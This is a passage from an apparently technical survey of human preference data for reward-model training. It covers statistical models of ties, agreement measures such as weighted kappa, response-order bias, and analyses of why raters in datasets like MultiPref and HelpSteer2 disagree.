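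When a scale forces a choice, an indifferent rater has to pick a winner anyway, and that answer looks like any other preference. Three indifferent raters who each pick at random will all agree a quarter of the time. In HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged each pair on a scale without a zero. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result, and 22 percent of pairs came out at zero. These zeros came from weak preferences that conflicted, such as −1, −1 and +1, and the researchers left those pairs out of training. With only one rater per pair, they could not have identified these pairs.

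*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested more directly how reliable weak preferences are. After three days, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs where they had first answered "much better" (73.9 percent), and in 17 of the 29 where they had answered "slightly better" (58.6 percent). With so few pairs, this difference could easily be due to chance. The slight preferences probably weren't pure guesses, though. Raters called 18 percent of all pairs "about the same", and if their second answers had been random with that same share of ties, they would have favoured the same response only about 41 percent of the time.

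The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" answers for training and testing. They used 291 of the 821 judgements and dropped 382 slight preferences and 148 ties, which is a lot of paid human work to discard based on 75 repeated comparisons.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of training on near ties as if they were ordinary wins. For each sentence in a translation dataset, they had a language model write 32 translations and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They paired the best translation with the worst to make a clear pair. To make a near tie, they paired the two different translations with the closest scores and counted the slightly higher-scoring one as the winner. Adding the near ties to DPO training made the translations worse at almost every setting, and the same happened in a summarising task where DPO's own scores identified the near ties.

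This supports dropping weak preferences if the only alternative is to treat them as full wins. But an automatic measure produced the near ties, and a human who compares two close answers carefully may notice a difference that the measure doesn't capture. The experiment also doesn't show whether the pairs or their labels cause the problem. Cohere excludes ties when it builds preference pairs from raters' scores, but in the last stage of reward-model training it gives trusted ties a target probability of 0.5, which pulls the reward model's scores for the two responses together.

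### Two models of ties

Statisticians worked out in the 1960s and 1970s how to give ties a probability of their own. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper began in 1967 from the limits of perception. In the Bradley–Terry model, a rater in effect perceives the score gap d = r_A − r_B plus some random noise, and picks A whenever the sum is above zero. Rao and Kupper assumed that the rater cannot detect differences smaller than a threshold α. The rater picks A if the perceived gap exceeds α, picks B if it falls below −α, and otherwise declares a tie:

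P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

In terms of worths, with λ = e^r and ν = e^α, this becomes

P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + ν·λ_B)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)·λ_A·λ_B / [(λ_A + ν·λ_B)(λ_B + ν·λ_A)]

Roger Davidson started in 1970 from a rule about choices instead of perception. The ratio of A's wins to B's should equal the ratio of their worths, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, whether or not ties are possible. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson added the requirement that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, that is, to the square root of their product. Because the three probabilities must add up to one, this gives

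P(A wins) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B + 2δ·√(λ_A·λ_B))

P(tie) = 2δ·√(λ_A·λ_B) / (λ_A + λ_B + 2δ·√(λ_A·λ_B))

where δ controls how common ties are. With ν = 1 or δ = 0, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns.

Suppose A has a worth of 3 and B a worth of 1, so the true gap is ln 3, or 1.10. Chen and colleagues set ν to 3 and δ to 1, so two equally good responses tie half the time in either model. The table shows how raters would then answer and the gap a developer would estimate with the plain Bradley–Terry formula after either dropping the ties or counting each tie as half a win for each response.

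| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Estimated gap, ties dropped | Estimated gap, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 1.61 | 0.85 |
| Davidson | 40.2% | 46.4% | 13.4% | 1.10 | 0.55 |

Dropping ties does not distort the estimated gap if Davidson's model is right, but inflates it by almost half if Rao and Kupper's is. Splitting ties makes the gap too small in both cases. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) warns that a model without ties gives a biased measure of preference strength. In the example, the size of that bias depends on how raters come to declare a tie.

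Data could help decide between the two models. When one response has a worth of 9 and the other a worth of 1, Rao and Kupper's model predicts ties in 21 percent of judgements and Davidson's in 38 percent. A developer would need many judgements per pair to see the difference, and would also have to allow for raters with different thresholds. An expert who never declares a tie, like the one Zhao and colleagues describe, has a threshold α of zero, so a single α cannot describe both that expert and a colleague who ties on a quarter of all pairs.

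Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO. Training still pushes the two scores apart when a pair has a winner, but it now pulls them together when the pair is a tie. In the Rao–Kupper version, the loss for a tie equals, up to a constant, the combined loss for one win by A and one win by B, each with a handicap of α. When the researchers labelled the near ties as ties, they could add them without the earlier loss of quality. The ties also kept the trained model closer to its starting point, which makes sense because DPO doesn't need to change the relative probability of two equally preferred responses. The labels were therefore at least part of the problem in the first experiment. It is still unknown whether ties declared by people would work as well.

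### What a tie measures

Both tie models assume that ties are most common when two items are close in quality. Data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two language models, partly support this. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of language models with at least 200 votes that weren't ties. Ties became rarer as one model's lead grew (a correlation of −0.575), and the median share of ties was 21.1 percent among the most closely matched pairs.

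*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) seems to contradict this. It reports that a question's difficulty and subjectivity predict a draw better than the closeness of the two models' ratings does. Rating systems such as Elo normally pull two models' ratings together after a draw. Skipping these updates improved the accuracy of predicting later results by a relative 1 to 3 percent across four rating systems and three datasets, even though those results still included draws.

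The two findings are compatible because they count different things. Over hundreds of questions, the quirks of single questions largely cancel out, and closely matched models tie more often. On a single question, a strong and a weak model may both correctly name the capital of France. Calling that a tie is fair to the responses, but it is weak evidence about how the models compare. A reward model scores responses, so the case against draws on leaderboards doesn't apply to ties in its training data.

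How an evaluator counts ties can also change a result. Suppose model A wins 50 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20. Its win rate is 62.5 percent if the evaluator drops the ties and 60 percent with Cohere's method, which counts each tie as half a win. It is 50 percent if every tie counts as a loss for A, a deliberately pessimistic rule that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* also tried. In the Arena data, including ties shrank the estimated lead mainly where models were already close, so dropping them makes close models look easier to tell apart than they are.

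### When neither response deserves to win

A plain tie option doesn't distinguish two excellent answers from two useless ones. Wang and colleagues' raters could answer "neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. The dataset codes this answer as −100, which has to be removed before any arithmetic because it is a flag rather than a score. Averaging it with two votes of +1, for example, would give about −33.

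For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed a pair if even one rater had given this answer. A pair with five raters has more chances of getting such a vote than a pair with three, and one rater who misreads the prompt can remove a good pair. But the rule keeps a reward model from learning an arbitrary order between two failed responses.

Discarding votes that both responses are bad also removes the scale's only judgement of absolute quality, which cannot be recovered from score differences. A developer could keep these votes as evidence that both responses fall below a fixed standard, much as Fang and colleagues add judgements against thresholds to comparisons. Without them, a reward model trained on the remaining pairs has seen few cases in which both responses were unacceptable.

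A rater may also be unable to judge the responses, which is different from finding them equal or both bad. Christiano and colleagues recorded "can't tell" separately from "tie" and trained on the ties but not on the "can't tell" comparisons. The audit in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* puts "both bad" and "cannot judge" under one label. That makes the label harder to act on, because two bad answers call for better responses, while a proof the rater can't follow should go to a rater who can.

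### Uneven steps and different habits

The steps on a rating scale are ordered but not necessarily equally far apart. Numbering them from −3 to +3 with no zero suggests equal spacing but makes the middle step larger, because −1 and +1 are two units apart while +1 and +2 are one. The numbering doesn't show whether raters actually treat the move from "slightly better for A" to "slightly better for B" as twice as large as the move from "slightly better" to "better".

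Raters can also place the boundaries between steps differently. Suppose Ana answers "slightly better" for quality gaps up to 0.5, "better" up to 2, and "much better" beyond that, while Ben sets his boundaries at 1 and 1.5. For a gap of 0.8, Ben gives a weaker answer than Ana ("slightly better" instead of "better"), but for a gap of 1.8 he gives a stronger one ("much better" instead of "better"). Adding or subtracting a constant therefore would not make their answers match. They still agree on which response is better, and neither gives a weaker answer for a larger gap.

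Afsharrad and colleagues let the reward model learn the boundaries from the data, and its accuracy barely changed when they shifted the labels by one step. This is reassuring if all the data share the same shift, but less so if the data mix raters like Ana with raters like Ben.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, two groups of raters seem to have used the scale very differently. Raters from the company Scale AI compared responses to the general, science and programming prompts, and their averaged preferences peak near −2 and +2. Raters from another company, Translated, compared responses to the prompts in languages other than English, and their averaged preferences have a single peak near zero. Since no individual could answer zero, that peak comes from averaging weak or conflicting answers.

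Wang, Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, while Translated's raters hedged more. The other is that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the models' answers differed less. These prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023, when weaker models may have led people to make simpler requests. The general and science prompts came from WildChat, which runs to April 2024.

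Other parts of the data help to check these explanations:

| Data | Raters' company | Source of prompts | Shape of preferences | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | one peak near 0 | 1.72 |
| HelpSteer3, general | Scale AI | WildChat | peaks near −2 and +2 | 2.04 |
| HelpSteer3, science | Scale AI | WildChat | peaks near −2 and +2 | 2.06 |
| HelpSteer3, programming | Scale AI | ShareGPT | peaks near −2 and +2 | 1.92 |
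| HelpSteer3, multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | one peak near 0 | 1.70 |

Neither the company nor the source of the prompts explains the two peaks by itself. Scale AI's raters produced a single peak in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the programming ratings have two peaks even though their prompts came from ShareGPT. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or programming answers may differ more, since code often either works or fails. Having both companies judge a few hundred of the same pairs would settle most of this.

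The cause of the difference matters to anyone who trains on preference strength. If it was the companies' habits, one company's "better" and the other's "slightly better" may mean the same gap in quality, but a loss that uses strength will treat them differently. The labels are correct as they stand if the prompts caused the difference.

### The order of the responses

In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6 percent of pairs and the first won 36.5 percent, while the rest scored zero. Most of the difference comes from slight preferences, which favoured the second response in 18.5 percent of pairs and the first in 14.8 percent. Wang and colleagues consider two possible explanations, that stronger models supplied the second response more often or that the response raters read last made a stronger impression.

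The second response also had the higher helpfulness score more often, in 39.3 percent of pairs compared with 33.9 percent for the first, although raters scored each response separately before comparing them. The second responses may have been slightly better, but reading order could also have influenced the scores.

In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average preference is almost exactly zero overall, but the programming pairs average −0.128, which favours the first response. The average in HelpSteer2-Preference is about half that size and favours the second response (+0.065). With roughly 9,000 pairs in each set, chance is unlikely to explain either average. A general habit of favouring the response read last should not reverse for code, so an uneven assignment of models to positions probably explains at least part of the imbalance. In Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, the painting labelled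 A won between 52.8 and 70.0 percent of the time, depending on the expert, which could also reflect either the labels or the paintings themselves.

The usual remedy for order bias is to randomise the order of the responses, as Cohere does in its evaluations. If order caused the whole imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference, being shown second would add about 0.13 to a response's score on the Bradley–Terry scale, enough to turn an even split into 53 to 47. A response that 75 percent of raters would prefer if order had no effect would then win 77.4 percent of the time in second place and 72.5 percent in first place. Random order brings the average to 74.9 percent, which almost removes the bias from the overall result, although it still affects individual judgements.

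Randomising the order of responses matters for reward models as well. A reward model's input doesn't include a response's position on the screen, so randomly assigned positions can only add noise to the labels. If one language model's responses always come second, the advantage of that position raises the ratings of its writing style, and the reward model can learn to score that style higher regardless of quality. The order should also vary between raters of the same pair. If they all see the same response last, the position biases their judgements in the same direction, and collecting more judgements won't remove the bias.

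## How far raters agree and why they differ

Two raters may disagree about a pair because one misread a response, they want different things from an answer, they understood the instructions differently, or one had no opinion and clicked something to move on. A developer would want to treat these cases differently, but the recorded votes look the same. Most datasets come with a single agreement statistic, and different statistics can give very different impressions of the same votes.

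### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs to which two raters give the same answer. It makes no allowance for luck: two people who flip coins to choose between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same mix of answers but assigned them to the pairs at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

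Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, so "better" against "slightly better" costs as much as two "much better" answers for opposite responses. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises a mismatch by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between the two raters' answers to the same pair. D_e is the average squared difference between every answer from one rater and every answer from the other, including answers to different pairs. Wang and colleagues used this version for HelpSteer2-Preference because it penalises −3 against +3 much more heavily than −1 against +1.

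Suppose Carla and Dev judge ten pairs on that dataset's scale, which runs from −3 to +3 without a zero:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | −3 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| Dev | −2 | −2 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 9, so D_o is 0.9. Comparing each of Carla's ten answers with each of Dev's gives 100 combinations with an average squared difference of 8.1. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.9/8.1, or 0.89. (Some software counts positions on the scale instead of the printed numbers, which makes −1 and +1 neighbours. That gives 0.88 here.)

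Carla and Dev gave identical answers to only four of the ten pairs, so their exact agreement is 40 percent. Chance would produce 17 percent, which makes plain kappa 0.28. Yet they preferred the same response in nine pairs. If Dev had answered −3 to the last pair instead of +3, exact agreement would have fallen only to 30 percent, but weighted kappa would have dropped by half, to 0.44.

Percentage agreement can also be high when kappa is low. Suppose two raters each prefer the second response in 90 of 100 pairs, perhaps because a stronger model wrote most of the second responses, and they agree on 84 pairs. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. If each rater had split their choices evenly, the same 84 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.68. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports such a gap for language models acting as judges. Their agreement averaged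 78 percent, but Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, averaged 0.39.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's student data, one student's verdicts in the two formats matched about as often as two students' verdicts on the same comparison, but weighted kappa was 0.50 for one student and 0.40 for two. Weighted kappa was lower for two students because it penalises reversals more than mismatches that involve a tie, and two students reversed each other in 19 percent of comparisons, while one student's verdicts reversed in 12 percent.

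Cohen's kappa compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing answers. Alpha has the same form, 1 − D_o/D_e, but its D_e is calculated from everyone's pooled answers, whereas kappa keeps each rater's mix of answers separate. With squared differences, alpha for Carla and Dev is also 0.89. Dsouza and Kovatchev found an alpha of 0.44 for the strength and direction of all comparisons, and −0.69 for the most contested ones. A negative value is expected there, since they picked those comparisons because the students' answers were far apart.

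An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they counted ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human raters compared research ideas from different AI systems. They gave the same answer in 44 percent of comparisons and named opposite winners in 10 percent. In the other 46 percent, one rater declared a tie and the other picked a winner. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 benchmark study by Zheng and colleagues in which human agreement was about 63 percent with ties and 81 percent without them.

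### Agreement before filtering

Early papers on human feedback reported agreement as a percentage. OpenAI reported in 2022 that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. The same year, Anthropic reported about 63 percent agreement between its researchers and its crowdworkers. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reported an average of 70 percent among up to ten raters. If chance agreement is 50 percent, 73 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and 63 percent to 0.26.

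More recent work measures agreement with weighted kappa. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained individual raters' answers for two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and calculated agreement before any filtering. Wang and colleagues did the same for HelpSteer2-Preference.

| Dataset | What each rater gave | Raters per pair | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
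| MultiPref | slight or significant preference, or a tie | 4 | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | a score from 1 to 5 for each response | 3 to 5 | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | one of six steps from −3 to +3 | 3 to 5 | 0.489 |

Subtracting each figure from 1 gives the average squared difference between two raters' answers to the same pair, as a share of what random matching would give. That share was 73 percent in MultiPref and 51 percent in HelpSteer2-Preference. Both agreement figures are far below those that developers report after removing outlying answers and contested pairs.

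The figures do not show that MultiPref's raters were worse. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues subtracted one response's score from the other's to get a preference, so the result contains the noise in both scores. They also included pairs that Nvidia had dropped from the public release because raters disagreed too much. If the HelpSteer2-Preference figure excludes those pairs, that alone would raise it. Kappa also depends on the material. A dataset with many clear-cut pairs has a wide spread of answers and a high D_e, so the same raters would get a higher kappa on it than on one with mostly close pairs.

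MultiPref's design makes it unusually useful for studying disagreement. Two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses from six models, and each rater could call either response slightly or significantly better or declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues hired 189 raters through the recruitment site Prolific and used education as one criterion for expertise.

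The dataset's makers assumed that raters within each group, experts and crowdworkers, do not vary. Jha (2026) tested that assumption in *Whose Gold?* and found that the two experts on a pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6 percent of the time and named opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Both groups' votes still ranked the six models in the same order, so a stable ranking is poor evidence that the individual labels are reliable.

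Some of the 9.2 percent must come from pairs of responses that are close in quality, rather than from expertise. If all four raters pick at random, the two groups will pick opposite winners in half of the cases where each group is unanimous. To measure what expertise adds, a researcher could randomly split each pair's four raters into two groups of two and count how often those groups pick opposite winners.

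Strength labels also help predict whether another rater will agree. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) took HelpSteer3 pairs with at least three raters, set one rater's answer aside, and kept the cases in which all the others preferred the same response. The stronger their preferences, the more often the rater set aside also chose that response. The test doesn't show whether the steps on the strength scale are evenly spaced, or what happens when the remaining raters disagree with each other.

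### Ten causes of divided judgements

To study why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. In HelpSteer2, they treated a one-point score difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. They found that 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's diverge. In 11 percent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

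The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100:

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one interpretation | 20% | 22% |
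| Response style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |

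One HelpSteer2 prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints the server's command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable interpretations. In a MultiPref pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. Disagreements about refusals occur mostly in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

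The three researchers agreed moderately well on the causes. Kappa, counting only exact matches between lists of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 and 0.62. The frequencies of the causes are rough because the samples are small. Even with 100 pairs, a cause that appears in 20 percent of the sample could plausibly affect 13 to 29 percent of all diverging pairs.

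### Whether the causes point to taste or error

From this analysis, Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences, not their mistakes. They count more than 75 percent of disagreements as influenced by factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt. The conclusion is plausible for many of their examples. A rater who prefers a 53-word response about necklaces to a 356-word one is probably not making a mistake. The pairs in which raters significantly preferred opposite responses also look more like differences of opinion than mistakes.

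But the list has no category for a careless or mistaken rater. The "Errors" category, which covers 24 percent of HelpSteer2's diverging pairs, refers to errors in the responses. If a rater makes a mistake by missing a false statement, the pair is still placed in this category. If a rater skims both responses and picks the wrong one, the researchers have no way to record it. They would therefore have found few rater errors with this method, however common they were.

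The researchers also assigned causes only to pairs on which raters had split. Responses to the same prompt often differ in length or format even when all raters agree about which is better. Without the same analysis of unanimous pairs, it is impossible to tell whether a difference in length makes a split more likely. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters. Agreement among the researchers shows that they interpreted the pairs in similar ways, but it doesn't establish why the raters voted as they did.

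Raters' ordinary inconsistency could also produce many splits by itself. Suppose all four raters really prefer the same response in each pair, but each rater independently picks the other one 12 percent of the time. About 40 percent of pairs would then have a split vote (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴ = 0.40). MultiPref's 39 percent figure leaves out splits with only slight preferences, so its true rate of splits is higher, but an error rate somewhat above 12 percent would account for those too.

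Such error rates are realistic. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants judged answers to their own queries and preferred the same response in 68 percent of pairs. Differences in taste between people can't explain this inconsistency, because each participant's choices were compared only with their own. A rater who picks their usual favourite 80 percent of the time would repeat a choice in 68 percent of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). Two people with identical tastes and the same inconsistency would also agree 68 percent of the time, which is within the range of the early figures for agreement between raters.

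That comparison is only suggestive, because the repeat study was small, used an unusual task, and counted a change from a preference to a tie as a failure to repeat. Still, showing that tastes differ requires evidence that two people agree with each other less often than each agrees with their own earlier judgements of the same pairs. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated judgements, so their data cannot provide that evidence.

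Rankings can also help show whether raters disagree because of noise or because they have different tastes. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics, checks how often majority preferences form cycles. Cycles are rarer than with random rankings if raters share one weak ordering with noise added, and more common if raters split into factions that are each consistent but have unrelated tastes. The average correlation between raters' rankings can't separate these cases because both can produce the same value. The test requires at least three responses per prompt, so developers can't apply it to most reward-model data.

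### Answers without a preference behind them

Both explanations so far assume that the rater had a preference and recorded it well or badly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumption often fails. It draws on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. People answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant, and adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the distribution of answers a great deal. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind.

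Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four types of response. They illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored model replies from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person had scored an identical reply to an identical prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart, and sorted them as follows:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Example of one person's scores | Cases |
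|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | no real opinion | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | a judgement that depends on what stands out at the moment | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | inattention or confusion about the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeats the prompt | 4 |
| Genuine preference | a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | 63 and 85 for a reply that agrees with a political statement | 1 |

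They propose four tests of whether an answer reflects a preference:

- Temporal consistency: the rater judges the same item again later.
- Framing consistency: the rater judges an item with the same meaning but different wording.
- Order consistency: the rater sees the same two responses in the opposite order.
- Cross-item consistency: the rater judges several items that involve the same value, and the researchers check whether the answers fit together.

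In this scheme, failing the temporal test suggests a non-attitude, failing the framing test suggests a constructed preference, and failing the order test suggests low effort.

The 44 cases show that large inconsistencies exist but not how common they are, because the researchers selected only inconsistent answers. In its broader estimates for PRISM, the paper reports inconsistent scores in 19.9 percent of similar items in one place and 54.9 percent in another, at the same similarity threshold. The researchers also could not observe what the raters were thinking. They called an answer a non-attitude partly because they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk fell into that category, as the definition nearly guarantees.

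For the framing test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They identified three pairs of prompts as equivalent. In 16.7 percent of cases, the same person's scores for the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor prompts may not be. One is a request for ways to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other is for ways to maximise power output while suppressing shutdowns. Raters as a group scored the first 15 points higher, so many of them seem to have seen a real difference between the two.

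Four other pairs of prompts did differ in harmfulness, and 7.9 percent of the answers put them in the wrong order by more than 15 points. These errors are harder to explain by wording, although the correct order again depends on the researcher's view of which prompt is worse.

### What filtering inconsistent raters changes

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistent raters affect majority-vote labels. They measured how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied among prompts about the same kind of harm, and divided this by the variation among randomly chosen prompts. They counted raters with a low ratio as consistent. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and recorded whether most of them gave it a score above 50. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority classification for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters also gave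 scores 13.2 points higher on average.

These scores are for single prompts on a 100-point scale, so they don't show how many labels would flip in a dataset of pairwise choices. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points one day and 100 the next might still prefer it to a rude reply on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues say that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes more direct than judging something abstract, and that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences.

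The 18.6 percent figure is also hard to match with the counts in the paper's appendix, which reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of the raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips are about 11 percent, and only the two counts together come close to 18.6 percent. Panels of five will also disagree by chance on prompts with average scores near 50, so a fair baseline would compare random panels from the full group.

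The measure of consistency is also a problem. Prompts about the same kind of harm can differ a lot in severity. A rater who gives 20 to a mild question about privacy and 90 to a request for help with stalking has used the scale sensibly, but gets a higher ratio than someone who gives both 90. This could explain part of the link between "consistent" answers and high harm scores. If so, filtering would remove some of the raters who make the finest distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

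Ghafouri and colleagues also discuss the objection that a noise model already accounts for this inconsistency. On this view, a rater who chooses A over B 75 percent of the time has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Thurstone originally interpreted inconsistency this way. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for many constructed preferences, but not for answers with no preference behind them or answers that depend on the wording or the order on the screen.

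The effect of non-attitudes on training probably depends on whether they lean in one direction. If raters with no opinion pick each response half the time, a reward model that sees enough such votes will learn equal scores, which is about right, although the developer has paid for useless labels. But if those raters tend to pick the longer response, or the one they read last, the reward model can learn a preference that nobody holds.

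### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers can distinguish these causes by collecting a little more data from the same raters. The table shows what to expect in clear cases:

| Cause of disagreement | Same pair again | Reworded instructions | Swapped order | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | the rater often corrects the answer | no regular change | no regular change | wrong about what a response contains |
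| Taste | same choice | same choice | same choice | same facts, different priorities |
| Different reading of the instructions | same choice | raters move closer together when the wording is more specific | same choice | different criteria |
| No preference | choice changes about half the time | choice may follow the wording | choice may follow the position | vague, or different each time |

Repeating pairs is the cheapest way to test whether a rater is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of a rater's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Consistency checks by experts cost far more. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) estimates that a full set, with 19,500 judgements, would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.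 It also found high inconsistency even among qualified human evaluators on difficult comparisons.

A few repeated items give only a rough estimate of one rater's consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 per person enough, but a rater who makes the same choice 70 percent of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50 to 90 percent on 20 repeats, a range that includes the 50 percent expected from guessing. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 raters judged an average of 75 or so items each, so repeating 5 to 8 percent would give only four to six repeats per person. Pooled across all raters, those repeats would still give a good estimate of the dataset's overall consistency.

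Repeats in the original order can also mislead, because a rater who has no opinion and always picks the second response will look perfectly consistent until someone swaps the two. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs after a delay and in reverse order. Raters were scoring how similar two responses are, which shouldn't depend on order, and they gave the same overall score in 16 of 24 repeats. They were evidently paying attention, since they gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks with two identical responses. But it's unclear whether the delay or the swap caused the changes, because every repeat involved both. Repeating some pairs in the same order and others in reverse would separate the two effects.

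Rewording a question requires care because a small change can alter its meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues treat "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but they treat asking whether a response is "accurate" and whether it is "accurate and complete" as different questions. A researcher can also deliberately make the wording more specific. Suppose one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will pass every repeat and swap because each applies a stable standard. If the raters begin to agree once the instructions define the word, the original wording was the problem. If they still disagree, a difference in taste is the more likely explanation.

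Written reasons can help show whether a disagreement comes from error or taste, without a second round of judgements. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had raters justify each choice. If a rater praises a calculation that the response got wrong, that suggests an error, while two raters who describe the same facts but rank them differently probably differ in taste. But a rater with no preference can invent a reason afterwards, so reasons are more convincing when the rater makes the same choice again in a repeat comparison.

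Raters can also explain disagreements after seeing each other's answers. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, raters sorted their disagreements into errors, subjective differences, and cases where both answers were correct. Their original answers were identical for 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where both were correct, agreement was at least 72 percent on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Labelling toxicity differs from choosing between responses, and raters may be reluctant to admit a mistake or too willing to give in to a colleague.

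Reading behaviour provides evidence that doesn't depend on raters' own accounts. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read a prompt and two responses before choosing. Many skipped the later part of a response, but the study found no link between reading less and disagreeing more. Rereading was associated with agreement, and long paths that looped back and forth were associated with disagreement. A looping path may mean that the rater was unsure, or that the pair was hard for anyone to judge. Showing the rater the pair again would help to tell which only if other raters also judged it twice, since a hard pair should make most of them inconsistent.

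## Combining several raters' judgements of one pair

A developer who collects several judgements of each pair needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change which response wins. In typical RLHF data collection, only one rater judges each pair, so no rule is needed. *ResponseRank* imitates that practice by training on one of MultiPref's four judgements per pair, drawn at random, but tests on the dataset's official labels, which come from a majority vote of all four.

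### Majority, mean and median

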